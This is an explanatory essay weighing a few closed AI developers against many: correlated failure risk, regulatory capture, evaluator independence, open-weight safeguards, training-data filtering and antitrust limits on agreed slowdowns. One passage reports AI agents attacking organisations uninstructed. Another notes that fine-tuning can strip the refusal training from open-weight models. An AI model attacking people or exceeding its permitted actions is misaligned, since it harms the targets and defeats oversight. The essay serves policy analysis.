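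Suppose that each developer has a 10 per cent chance of releasing a model with a serious flaw in a given year. With one developer, there is a 10 per cent chance that every customer is exposed. With three independent developers, the chance that all their models are flawed is

0.1^3 = 0.1 per cent

but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 27 per cent. A single developer is therefore safer if one flawed model could cause a catastrophe, while several are safer if the main danger is that everything fails together. Real developers are less independent than this, because they use similar methods. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

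Large companies also help write the rules that bind them. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation in June 2026, the same week Altman met congressional leaders, as Khan (2026) notes in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. Companies understand their technology better than most officials do, but they can recommend rules that they already meet and that newcomers would find expensive. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes this objection to pacing. Some legislation exempts developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue to avoid this problem, though Lawfare reports that start-ups doubt such exemptions spare them the burden of the rules.

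Evaluators may not be fully independent either. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and that Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face. A month later, Nvidia, which plans to buy Hugging Face, bought shares in Anthropic. If Nvidia buys Hugging Face and the discussions lead to an agreement, Hugging Face would be assessing a company in which its owner has invested.

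### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run it, and no government can supervise all these users. People who consider the model dangerous will see this as a serious loss of control. But publication also lets researchers examine the model's parameters, test it and train a corrected version without the developer's permission, which they would need for a closed model.

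The safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove than those on closed models. Developers usually wait until near the end of training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo this. The developer of a closed model can also block suspicious requests, suspend accounts and withdraw a faulty version, but a developer can't do any of this to a copy that someone else is running.

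Developers can measure some of the risk before they release a model's weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber security. The trained model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3 and added little to the biological capabilities of existing open models. This was reassuring about releasing gpt-oss, but OpenAI was testing its own product, and a stronger model could give a different result.

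A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. However, they could still use dangerous information in a prompt. The method may work less well for cyber attacks, since much of the knowledge they require is also useful for ordinary programming and defence.

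Restricting only closed models gives society limited time to prepare, because open models trail them by about four months on average. A six-week delay by every closed developer would use up around a third of that lead if open developers continued at the same pace. Open developers might slow down too, since some train on closed models' answers. Anthropic has called for action against large-scale copying of this kind but says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to Willison.

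### Where the two sides disagree

People who disagree about concentration often disagree about how dangerous the models are. Those who expect that a single stolen or badly trained model could soon kill millions of people have a strong reason to want few developers and closed weights, while those who expect dangers to grow gradually, with time for defenders to adapt, have more reason to fear the companies' power. The incidents of 2026 support parts of both views. AI agents attacked organisations without being instructed to, but Amodei acknowledges that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

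The two sides also disagree about whether governments can supervise a few firms. The restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models show that officials can act quickly when they already have the legal power. New laws take much longer, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

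An effective regulator would also concentrate power. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei discusses how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could switch it off. The Forethought researchers likewise include heads of state among the people who might use AI to seize power. Supervision would be safer if courts could review the regulator's decisions and independent evaluators could publish their findings.

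Competition law may prevent AI developers from agreeing among themselves to slow down. If four developers agreed to release no better models for six months, each could keep its prices up without worrying about losing customers to a competitor's new model. Customers would lose out even if the companies' only motive was safety. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat such an agreement as an illegal restriction on output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Existing legal protection for joint research covers such agreements only in part.

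Felstead and the Lawfare author want the authorities to make more room for cooperation on safety. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. Cooperation reduces competition only slightly when companies warn each other about a dangerous behaviour in their models, but greatly when they agree on release dates.

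A law that set the same limits for every frontier developer would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than agreeing among themselves to slow down. Amodei prefers this approach partly because it would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. Without such a law, the legally safest way for a company to slow down is to do so alone, as Anthropic has, and accept the risk that its competitors will not follow.
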